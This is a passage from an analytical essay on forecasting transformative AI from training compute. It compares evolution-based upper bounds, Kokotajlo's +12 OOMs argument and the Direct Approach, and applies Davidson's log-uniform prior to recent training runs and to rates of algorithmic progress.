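| Computation per animal | 10^4 FLOP/s | 750 to 1.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s | 7.5 × 10^39 to 1.5 × 10^43 FLOP |

The total would range from about 10^39 FLOP, with every factor at its lowest value, to about 5 × 10^44 FLOP, with every factor at its highest. The compute needed to simulate a synapse affects the estimates for worms and people alike, so if each pulse took a hundred times as many operations as Carlsmith's central figure implies, lifetime compute and evolution compute would both rise by two orders of magnitude and the ratio between them would stay the same.

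Cotra also lists kinds of computation that her product leaves out. Evolution had to produce the precursors of neurons before it could produce neurons. For ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, make an earlier estimate by counting neurons. They start with 10^19 insects and give each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which they consider generous. They then multiply by ten to include birds, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run, and a detailed one can take ten million times as much. They conclude that re-running a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, although the inputs they list put the lower end nearer 10^34.

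Those figures are rates, so they can't be compared directly with Cotra's total. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the published range amounts to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the total is about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, three thousand times Cotra's figure. The difference arises because Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons as a world of nematodes would contain, 30 times as much computation per neuron, and three times as many seconds.

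### Why evolution compute might be a ceiling

The argument for an upper bound has four steps:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence.
2. It did so by blind search, with about 10^41 FLOP of computation in nervous systems.
3. Developers with that much compute could repeat the search and get a similar result.
4. They can also improve on the search, so they will probably need less.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this from a looser argument that if a blind process could produce intelligence, clever engineers can't find it extremely difficult. The looser argument can't be used to estimate how much compute engineers need. The upper bound depends on the more specific claim that an evolutionary search on a computer could match natural evolution.

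The fourth step has the most support. Natural selection often worked against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of evolution involved selection for other things, such as traits that helped in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, using gradually harder tests.

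Cotra adds that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many would make a search most efficient. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die in a flood. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could cut the computation by many orders of magnitude by avoiding such waste, but they can't say whether the reduction is 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

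Machine learning gives some direct evidence that the saving is large. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP. Over the course of evolution, animals' nervous systems did that much computation in a hundredth of a second. Cotra points out that if developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. GPT-6 Astra's training run would correspond to less than two minutes of evolution.

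### Simulating a world as well as its brains

Evolution took place in the real world, so its environment required no compute. Developers who repeated the search would have to simulate the surroundings in which animals lived, competed and died, but Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of the compute this would take. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested two reference points: the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere that ran at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running such hardware for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41.

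However, that calculation includes only one copy of Minecraft, which could not hold 10^21 worms. If every animal needed its own copy, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the worm inside it, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. For an animal with a human-sized brain, the same environment would add only 0.05 percent. The environment therefore adds a lot of computation for the early part of evolution, when brains were tiny, but little for the later part, unless the world has to be much more detailed than Minecraft.

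At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating living things and their surroundings at the level of molecules. This would take about 10^60 FLOP, assuming 1 FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think that rate is far too low, but they also doubt that every atom in every body mattered for the evolution of intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. A purpose-built environment could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. It might also test a creature using far fewer operations than its brain would perform over a natural lifetime. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody has evolved a general intelligence in a simple environment, so we don't know how detailed the environment must be.

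Developers with enough compute would still need to know what environment to build. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argues that they would also need bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to the world, and a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched. She thinks nobody yet knows how to specify that space. Brains have complicated feedback connections and can change their structure during life, whereas the neural networks of 2020 mostly had a fixed structure. Lin doesn't expect the simulated world to hold up progress, although it could use a significant share of the compute.

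Cotra assumes that developers have suitable data and environments when she estimates how likely evolution compute is to be enough. Someone who doubts that assumption should think it more likely than she does that 10^41 FLOP would not be enough.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities for how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, intelligence requires so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In either case, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, because observers can only see outcomes that allow observers to exist.

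The effect could undermine the third step of the ceiling argument. Suppose each complete repetition of Earth's history produces general intelligence with probability p. Developers would need 1/p repetitions on average, so the expected compute is 10^41/p FLOP. If p is one in a million, that is 10^47 FLOP. If p is one in 10^1000, the expected compute is too large to be a useful ceiling.

How much we can learn about p from our own existence depends on a philosophical dispute. The self-indication assumption counts one's existence as evidence for theories under which more observers exist. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption strongly supports that view, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this objectionable. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random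 member of the observers who actually exist. They would then expect to find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets were, so they would need other evidence to estimate p.

Other animals provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. In slides on the same subject, Shulman points to octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. The selection effect guarantees that one lineage reached human intelligence, but we would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were unintelligent. A fairly high level of animal intelligence therefore seems easy to evolve from a flatworm.

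Shulman sees three explanations. Human-level intelligence may also be easy to evolve. The step from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human may be hard. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain, and all its clever descendants benefited from the same luck. In the last case, three clever lineages would be little more evidence than one.

Ege Erdil, then of Epoch AI, has estimated how large a correction is reasonable. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, he started from a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which life must pass through about six very unlikely steps, and one planet in about 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that expands through space. The correction would be 20 orders of magnitude if developers had to search 10^20 planets one after another. But Erdil noted that many separate searches are much less useful than a single longer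 one, and concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

In a simplified calculation, doubling the length of a search roughly doubles the chance of a single unlikely step, but it multiplies the chance of six such steps happening in order by about 2^6, or 64. To raise the chance of all six by a factor of 10^20, the search has to run only about 2,200 times as long, because 2,200^6 is roughly 10^20. With three steps, it would have to run almost five million times as long.

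Erdil also gives a reason for making no correction. If Hanson's hard steps are spread evenly through evolutionary history, the last one happened about 300 million years ago, whereas the abilities that distinguish human intelligence may have developed within the past 10 million years, too quickly to include a hard step. This argument works only if general intelligence doesn't depend on some earlier stroke of luck, such as Shulman's extensible brain.

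AI developers don't have to repeat the origin of life or the evolution of complex cells, so it doesn't matter how improbable those steps were. Luck matters only in the part of the evolutionary search that they can't skip.

### An estimate from the Earth's energy

Erdil proposed another way to limit evolution's computation. The Earth absorbs and re-radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit turns this into at most 10^47 erased bits a year at the temperature of outer space. Erdil then subtracts:

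- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes hundreds of bit erasures
- 4 to 5, because real physical systems work far above the minimum
- 2 to 3, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- 2, because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than space

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. If all the deductions are at the low or high end of his ranges, the total runs from 10^43 to 10^46.

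Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human. They divide the power a person uses by the brain's rate of computation to get the energy per FLOP, then repeat the calculation with the brain's power alone. The average joule that reaches the Earth presumably produces less computation than a joule in a human body, so they treat the result as an upper bound on evolution's computation.

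| Estimate | Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nervous systems | 10^41 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The body's energy efficiency | Upper bound 1.67 × 10^40, best guess 1.79 × 10^37 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | The brain's energy efficiency | Upper bound 6.07 × 10^40, best guess 8.67 × 10^37 |
| Erdil | Landauer's principle, with deductions | 10^45 |
| Erdil | Cotra's figure, corrected for luck | 10^41 to 10^47 |
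| Meandering Moose | Molecular simulation | 10^60 |

In their conclusions, Ahuja and Schmidt suggest replacing 10^41 with 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP. This figure seems to combine the digits of their best guess with the exponent of their upper bound, 1.67 × 10^40. Either value would lower the prior's upper bound by about three-quarters of an order of magnitude.

The new figure is harder to reproduce than Cotra's. A brain that runs at 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, the solar energy reaching the Earth over a billion years would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's result is six and a half orders of magnitude lower, so it must include further large deductions, perhaps for energy that never reached a nervous system. The result then depends much more on the size of those deductions than on the flow of energy from the sun, which is well measured.

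An energy estimate also can't settle the objection about the environment. A falling leaf uses very little energy, but a computer may need much more to simulate it accurately. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge this, and call the whole conversion of evolution into FLOP weird. They set out to estimate how much computation a minimal environment would need, but found it too hard.

### How soft the ceiling is

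None of these objections shows that 10^41 FLOP would be too little, but together they make it unreasonable to be certain that it would be enough. Davidson reserves 20 percent of the probability in his log-uniform model for requirements above evolution compute. Cotra gives about a 10 percent chance that training a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020 would take more compute than any of her hypotheses predicts. She considers 25 percent defensible but doesn't see how someone would defend 50 percent.

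Cotra's and Davidson's figures are closer than they look. Cotra gives another 10 percent to her most compute-intensive hypothesis, whose median is 10^41 FLOP, so about half of that probability is also above 10^41. Her total probability above evolution's compute is therefore at least 15 percent.

She has another reason for confidence besides evolution's success. A training run of 10^41 FLOP would have been almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond anything developers could afford in 2020. She thinks even experts who are very pessimistic about machine learning have rarely considered what such a run could do, so they have little basis for being sure it would fail. The objection about luck doesn't apply to this argument, because the progress of machine learning doesn't depend on how intelligence evolved.

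Davidson also has a model, the evolutionary anchor, in which the median is 10^41 FLOP, the estimated compute of evolution. It uses his main framework and starts at 10^21 FLOP. He chose a 50 percent chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP because he wanted a conservative hypothesis and because the framework handles end-points badly.

With his usual settings, the probability of success by the time developers have covered a fraction x of the range, measured in orders of magnitude, is x/(1 + x). At 10^27 FLOP, x is 6/20 and the probability is 23 percent. The table compares this with the log-uniform model.

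| | Log-uniform, 20% tail mass | Evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that 10^27 FLOP suffices | 24% | 23% |
| Probability that 10^41 FLOP suffices | 80% | 50% |
| Initial probability of a requirement from 10^40 to 10^41 FLOP | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| After failures up to 10^27 FLOP, chance that the next tenfold increase suffices | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| After failures up to 10^27 FLOP, probability that nothing up to 10^41 suffices | 26% | 65% |

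The two models assign almost the same probability to the first six orders of magnitude, because the evolutionary anchor concentrates its smaller total probability near the start of the range. They differ greatly on whether evolution's computation would be enough. The log-uniform model suits someone who accepts the ceiling argument with some reservations. Someone who uses the evolutionary anchor thinks developers with all of evolution's computation would have only an even chance of success, and after failures up to 10^27 FLOP, expects that no amount of computation in the range will be enough.

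### A trillion times the compute of 2020

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued for a much lower ceiling in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that developers with 2020 algorithms suddenly had twelve more orders of magnitude of compute. This would allow a training run of about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, up from 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 but still less than a hundred-thousandth of evolution compute.

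Kokotajlo described several projects that this would make possible. Developers could train an enormous agent on a large collection of computer games, or build a language model far larger than GPT-3 and have many copies work together. They could simulate a scanned human brain and adjust whatever the scan had missed. They could also run an artificial version of evolution, improved enough to make up for having less compute than the original. He thought at least one of these projects would very likely produce transformative AI.

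His argument doesn't depend on any single project. If four independent projects each had a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent. But the projects may well fail for the same reason, for example because general intelligence needs an idea that nobody had in 2020. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40 percent.

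The main objection to Kokotajlo's ceiling is that nobody could test the projects, and his confidence rests on how plausible they sound. Cotra considered many of the same possibilities, but her hypothesis weights put very roughly half of the probability above 10^35 FLOP. The thought experiment also multiplies the compute available for research, so developers could run many preliminary experiments that a training total doesn't include. Without those experiments, a single run of 3 × 10^35 FLOP might be much less likely to succeed.

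### Imitating human experts

The Direct Approach derives an upper bound from the performance of language models, without estimating the computation of the brain or evolution. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. They then calculate how much compute it would take to train such a model.

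The method measures a model's k-performance, which is the average amount of output a judge has to see before reliably identifying the model. For example, suppose a grandmaster needs to watch 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games are much shorter, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. But a program that plays as well as a grandmaster isn't necessarily hard to tell from one, because it can play superbly in a style that no human would use. The method therefore gives an upper bound, since a developer may find an easier way to reach expert performance than copying experts.

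For text, the calculation uses a model's loss. The gap between the loss and its irreducible minimum is also the average evidence that each token (a word or part of a word) gives an ideal judge about whether a human or the model wrote it. If the judge wants to be 90 percent confident, the average number of tokens needed is about 1.8 divided by the gap. Human judges notice less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor s:

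k ≈ 1.8s / (loss − irreducible loss)

In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the gap shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154 when developers divide the training compute C optimally between model size and data. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies k by only 1.42, and a tenfold increase in k requires six and a half orders of magnitude more compute.

Epoch AI publishes a version of the model with a median slowdown of about 53. In that version, the gap at 10^25 FLOP is about 0.14, so an ideal judge needs 13 tokens and a human needs about 680, or roughly a page. Epoch AI's staff also estimated how much of a model's text would have to pass as human-written for the model to do transformative scientific work, giving a distribution with a median of about 21,000 tokens. Going from 680 to 21,000 tokens is a 31-fold increase, which takes 9.7 orders of magnitude more compute and gives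 a ceiling of about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

This is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it is extremely sensitive to two guesses. The table shows what the same formula gives for other values from Epoch AI's ranges.

| Slowdown factor | Tokens that must pass | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 21,000 | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 290 | 21,000 | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 10 | 21,000 | 3 × 10^39 FLOP |
| 53 | 2,000 | 10^28 FLOP |
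| 53 | 222,000 | 2 × 10^41 FLOP |

Barnett and Besiroglu propose to reduce this uncertainty by experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. They also suggest checking the method on games such as chess and Go, where the compute actually needed is known. A scaling law fitted to internet text may also fail for scientific writing, or when extrapolated ten orders of magnitude in compute beyond the data.

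The more basic objection is that writing like a scientist is different from doing science. A model could write a paper that no reader could distinguish from a real one, but if it made up the measurements, the paper would pass the test without adding to knowledge. To replace the scientist, the model would also have to choose worthwhile experiments and carry them out, and a judge who sees only the text can't check that.

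Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound and thinks it is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement if models that predict text remain the dominant approach. To turn the bound into a central estimate, it shrinks each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. This reduces the 5 × 10^34 FLOP above to about 8 × 10^31. The size of this adjustment is a judgement too, and the adjusted distribution still has a long tail of high requirements. A forecaster who used the Direct Approach to set the upper end of a log-uniform prior would therefore also need to put some probability above that end.

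## From the prior to a probability by a given year

To turn a log-uniform prior into a probability for a given year, a forecaster also has to predict how large training runs will be by then. Davidson did this for 2036 with a few lines of arithmetic in a footnote to his 2021 report.

### Davidson's forecast for 2036

Davidson started from GPT-3, the largest training run at the time, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. He assumed that the price of compute would fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2036, after a fall of 11 orders of magnitude since 1956. He considered a low-spending case, in which the largest run by 2036 costs $100 million, and a high-spending case, in which it costs $100 billion.

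Davidson called the low case conservative because spending on the largest training runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The high case comes from the top end of a tentative forecast by Cotra. Davidson thought developers would spend that much only if earlier investments had produced promising and profitable systems.

A budget of $100 million is about 22 times the cost of GPT-3, or 1.3 orders of magnitude more. Cheaper compute adds another 2 orders of magnitude, so the low case is 3.3 above GPT-3, at about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The high case is 6.3 above, at about 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

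Davidson's prior assigns 4 percent to each order of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP. Developers had covered 2.7 of these by 2020, which accounted for 10.8 percent of the probability. Because AGI had not arrived, the probability for each remaining order of magnitude rises to 4 percent divided by 89.2 percent, or about 4.5 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15 percent if developers cover 3.3 more orders of magnitude by that year, or 28 percent if they cover 6.3 more.

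Davidson's main text and table give 29 percent for the high case, not 28. The figure of 2.7 orders of magnitude should be 2.5, since 3 × 10^23 is 300 times 10^21. Correcting it changes 4.5 percent to 4.4 percent and leaves both results almost the same.

A more important simplification is that the calculation treats spending and the compute requirement as independent. If a developer spends $100 billion on one run, earlier systems were probably impressive, which is some evidence that the requirement is not far above the compute they used. The chance of AGI in the high case should therefore be somewhat above 28 percent. The chance in the low case should be somewhat below 15 percent, because developers may have stopped at $100 million after larger systems disappointed them.

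### Comparison with his other compute models

Davidson also estimates the probability of AGI by 2036 with three other models based on compute. Two are the lifetime and evolutionary anchors. The third starts with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year of research and converts it into a chance for each increase in compute, treating one doubling of total research time as equivalent to five doublings of compute.

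| Model | $100 million run | $100 billion run | Equal weight on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted from research time | 7.0% | 13% | 11% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | 18% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| Average of the four | 11% | 20% | 15% |

Some of the figures in the last column don't quite match the other two columns. Davidson gives 17 percent for the evolutionary anchor in an earlier table, and the two research-time figures average 10 percent, not 11.

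The log-uniform model gives the highest probability in both cases, partly because it includes only the few failures since 10^21 FLOP. The evolutionary anchor also starts there, which Davidson estimates raises its forecast from about 12 to about 17 percent. Its forecast is still lower than the log-uniform model's because it assigns a lower probability to 10^41 FLOP being enough.

The equal-weight forecast ranges from 11 to 22 percent depending on the model, and the log-uniform forecast ranges from 15 to 29 percent depending on the budget. For a forecaster in 2021, predicting budgets therefore mattered about as much as choosing a prior.

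Davidson gives the four models equal weight. Without the log-uniform model, the average would fall from 15 to about 13 percent. Compute-based models have about a third of the weight in his overall forecast of 8 percent, so leaving out the log-uniform model would lower that forecast by less than one percentage point.

### The same calculation with recent training runs

Training compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's low case. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, used roughly three-quarters of the amount in his low case for 2036. If the outside estimate of almost 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is right, developers have passed the 2036 level ten years early.

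At the prices Davidson assumed, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would have cost about $1.8 billion. So either developers spent much more than in his low case, or compute prices fell faster than he expected, or both.

We can apply Davidson's prior to the new figures, though he did not calculate these results himself. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 5.7 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, and that range has a prior probability of 22.8 percent. If no system so far counts as transformative, the probability for each further order of magnitude rises from 4 percent to 4 ÷ 0.772, or about 5.2 percent. The probability that even 10^41 FLOP would not be enough rises from 20 to 26 percent. Starting from 10^27 FLOP instead gives 5.3 percent per order of magnitude, so the disagreement about the largest run hardly affects the result.

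The failure of training runs since 2020 to produce transformative AI is only weak evidence against the prior. Grok 4 used 3.2 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, but under the prior as of 2020, an increase of that size had only a 14 percent chance of being enough.

The forecast for 2036 now depends mainly on how fast training compute will grow. The table starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

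| Growth of the largest run from 2026 to 2036 | Orders of magnitude added | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches Davidson's high case, 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 3.1 | 16% |
| Fivefold a year until 2030, then only as fast as compute gets cheaper | 3.5 | 18% |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 7.0 | 36% |

The last row extends the recent trend for ten years, which is hard to believe. A run in 2036 would use about 5 × 10^33 FLOP and cost $750 trillion at Davidson's projected prices, several times the world's annual output. Even if compute were ten times cheaper than he projected, it would cost $75 trillion. If training compute is all that matters, a forecast of 16 to 18 percent is more realistic.

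### Including better algorithms

Those forecasts ignore algorithmic progress. To include it, a forecaster can state the requirement in effective compute, measured here relative to 2020 algorithms. With better algorithms, past training runs have already covered more of the range, and future runs will cover the rest faster.

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient between 2020 and 2026, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP amounts to 5 × 10^29 effective FLOP, which is 8.7 orders of magnitude above the prior's lower bound. If that run did not produce transformative AI, each further order of magnitude has a probability of about 6.1 percent of doing so. Fivefold annual growth in physical compute adds 0.7 orders of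 magnitude a year, and better algorithms add 0.5. The total of 1.2 orders of magnitude gives a probability of about 7.4 percent for transformative AI in the next year.

The next table repeats this calculation with other estimates of algorithmic progress. The last row uses the combined rate from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain since 2020 | Chance per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance in the next year |
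|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | None | 5.2% | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| Compute needed halves every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range | 5-fold | 5.4% | 0.82 | 4.4% |
| Halves every 16 months, as in image recognition | 23-fold | 5.6% | 0.92 | 5.2% |
| Half an order of magnitude a year | 1,000-fold | 6.1% | 1.20 | 7.4% |
| Thirtyfold a year in total, including post-training | 90,000-fold | 7.0% | 1.48 | 10.3% |

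The chance of success in the next year almost triples between the first row and the last. Most of the increase comes from training compute crossing the range faster, since the chance per order of magnitude rises only from 5.2 to 7.0 percent.

The faster rates are hard to extrapolate far. If algorithms kept improving by half an order of magnitude a year and physical compute kept growing fivefold a year, effective compute would pass 10^41 FLOP in early 2036. At the rate in the last row, it would pass that level by about 2033. Researchers have measured algorithmic gains over a few years and on particular tasks, and some improvements help only at a certain scale or with certain abilities, so the gains may not keep multiplying across ten more orders of magnitude.

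Changing the reference year while keeping the same numbers for the bounds also changes the prior, and therefore the result. If the forecaster uses the algorithms of 2026 as the reference, past algorithmic gains no longer count. With algorithms improving by half an order of magnitude a year, the chance in the next year is then 6.2 percent instead of 7.4, because 10^41 FLOP with the algorithms of 2026 is equivalent to 10^44 with those of 2020.

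### Spreading probability over years

The relation between orders of magnitude and years is simple. If each order of magnitude has probability h, and compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then

probability per year = h × g

If g is constant, a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of compute is also spread evenly over years. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, each year until about 2046 has a 3.6 percent chance of being the first in which developers use enough compute. Training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP by then, and the remaining 26 percent of the probability is on requirements above that.

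These are the probabilities as seen from today, before any further failures.

Under a log-uniform prior, a period gets more probability per year than a later one only if compute grows faster during it. Steady growth, however fast, doesn't make transformative AI more likely to arrive in the next few years than in the years just after them. If compute grew twice as fast and never slowed, each year would have twice the probability, but compute would cross the prior's range in half the time.

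The path that slows in 2030 shows how strong this effect can be. Until 2030, transformative AI has a 3.6 percent chance of arriving in each year. After that, compute grows only as fast as its price falls, an eighth of an order of magnitude a year, and the yearly chance drops to about 0.65 percent. Arrival is therefore more than five times as likely in any year before 2030 as in any year after it. Yet the total chance by 2030 is only 14 percent, and the median date is around 2085.

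### The case for the late 2020s

Aschenbrenner argues that forecasters should spread their probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over the coming decades. Because effective compute is growing unusually fast, he expects the most likely year for AGI to be in the late 2020s, even for someone whose median is later. The section of his essays that makes this argument is headed "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust", as reproduced in Rose-Hulman's class slides *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024).

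He gives three reasons to expect a slowdown:

- **Spending:** Developers are using a rapidly rising share of the economy's output for their largest runs. Once a run costs about a trillion dollars, spending can't grow much faster than the economy.
- **Hardware:** Chips have improved quickly at AI work because designers specialised them for it and switched to less precise arithmetic. Designers can make these changes only once.
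- **Algorithms:** By the end of the decade, a large share of the world's best technical talent may already be working on AI, and researchers will have found many of the easier improvements.

If all three are right, the conclusion about the most likely year follows from a log-uniform prior. But "bust" is misleading, because the prior can still put most of its probability after 2030. A slowdown spreads that probability over many more years without reducing it.

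Aschenbrenner also calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but a log-uniform prior gives this only limited support. He expected effective compute to grow by roughly 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after his essay. Under a prior with Davidson's bounds and tail, that much growth from GPT-4 gives a 15 to 29 percent probability of AGI.

The rest of his case compares AI systems with people. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of similar size to produce an expert worker. This argument is about what each order of magnitude achieves, so a forecaster who accepts it no longer has a reason to spread the probability evenly.

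Shulman made a similar argument a year earlier, in Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). The compute used in AI systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since the early 1950s. A little more than half of that growth came between 1952 and 2010, and the rest in the following 13 years. Developers were therefore increasing compute by each order of magnitude about four times as fast as before, and Shulman inferred that the chance of AI in each year was unusually high.

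He described his own prior in the 2000s as roughly uniform, with some weight on 10^25 operations, some on 10^30 and some on 10^35. He thought it very unlikely that AI could work with a tiny fraction of an insect's computation, or that developers could do no better than brute-force evolution. In 2005 he would also have adjusted this prior to give less probability to the next five or ten years, because he saw nothing that looked close to AGI.

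By 2023, Shulman expected current growth to cover about half the remaining orders of magnitude in roughly ten years. A uniform prior then puts half its probability in that period, provided AI is possible at all. He thought the rapid progress of language models supported this forecast.

Shulman's figure of one half depends partly on where he puts the upper bound. GPT-4 is 15.7 orders of magnitude below 10^41 FLOP, so covering half of that range in ten years would take growth of almost 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. But his upper bound is the evolution estimate reduced by some simple savings. If those savings were worth five orders of magnitude, half the range would be only 5.3, which a developer could cover in ten years even if growth slowed somewhat.

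### Will growth slow?

There is a strong economic argument that physical compute can't keep growing at its recent rate. In his interview with Patel, Shulman cited estimates that the compute a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, while training budgets were doubling about every six months. Together these give growth of about 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, four-fifths of it from budgets. If budgets stopped growing, the yearly chance of transformative AI from growth in physical compute would fall from about 3.9 percent to 0.8 percent.

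At Davidson's prices, if training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a run would cost more than a trillion dollars by about 2031. A government or a very profitable company might pay that much once, but nobody could keep quadrupling its spending every year. Shulman also expected that after chip technology stopped improving, making the same chips in huge numbers would bring one more large saving, perhaps tenfold. After that, the cost of energy would limit further growth.

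*The case for AGI by 2030*, part of a careers guide, reaches a similar date. It predicts that the main drivers of progress, including larger models and more training in reasoning, will continue until 2028 and perhaps 2032. After that, progress will probably slow significantly unless AI systems have begun to speed it up themselves.

It is too early to tell from the training runs themselves whether growth has begun to slow. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the record for training compute only doubled in about a year, when the earlier trend would have produced at least a fivefold increase. But both estimates are so rough that the true increase could have been close to the trend.

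Algorithmic progress affects the median date even more. Suppose again that physical compute grows fivefold a year until 2030 and then only as it gets cheaper. The median is around 2085 without algorithmic progress, and around 2035 if algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year throughout. So a forecaster who is fairly sure that budget growth will slow can still be very uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive.

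AI could also speed up growth by helping with research. Shulman discusses a case in which software efficiency doubles every eight months and AI assistance shortens this to four. That would add almost half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year and weaken the case for a peak in the 2020s. But AI that doubles the speed of research may already be close to transformative, so a forecast that includes this speedup is partly circular.

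### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should have a wide distribution over dates rather than short or long timelines. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval spans 3 to 100 years from now.

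His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who holds a narrow range of dates must consider it very unlikely that equally capable people from other fields see the matter more clearly. Many of those people also have wide distributions. In every forecast in Epoch AI's 2023 collection, the probability took at least 50 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

Ord uses Kokotajlo as an example because people often associate him with very short timelines. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives it only a 27 percent chance of arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. If Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his forecast, most listeners would misunderstand him.

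This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's claim about the most likely year. When growth in compute slows, the most likely year under a log-uniform prior can fall in the 2020s even though the median is decades later. Ord's objection applies to people who plan only for the most likely year.

The distributions that Ord collects mostly have this shape, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates. The similarity is only weak support for a log-uniform prior, because many other assumptions would produce the same shape. Disagreement among experts is also weak evidence about compute in particular, and some of it exists because the experts are forecasting different things. The disagreement is a good reason to keep the distribution wide, but a forecaster can't use it to decide how much probability to put on the next tenfold increase in compute.

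Different methods can give similar answers for practical decisions. Ord considers writing a book, which would take about five years to have an effect. He gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If growth slows in 2030, the log-uniform prior gives a 15 percent chance of transformative AI within five years when only physical compute counts, and 33 percent when algorithms keep improving by half an order of magnitude a year. Under all three estimates, the book would probably have an effect before transformative AI arrives.

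## How much the bounds decide

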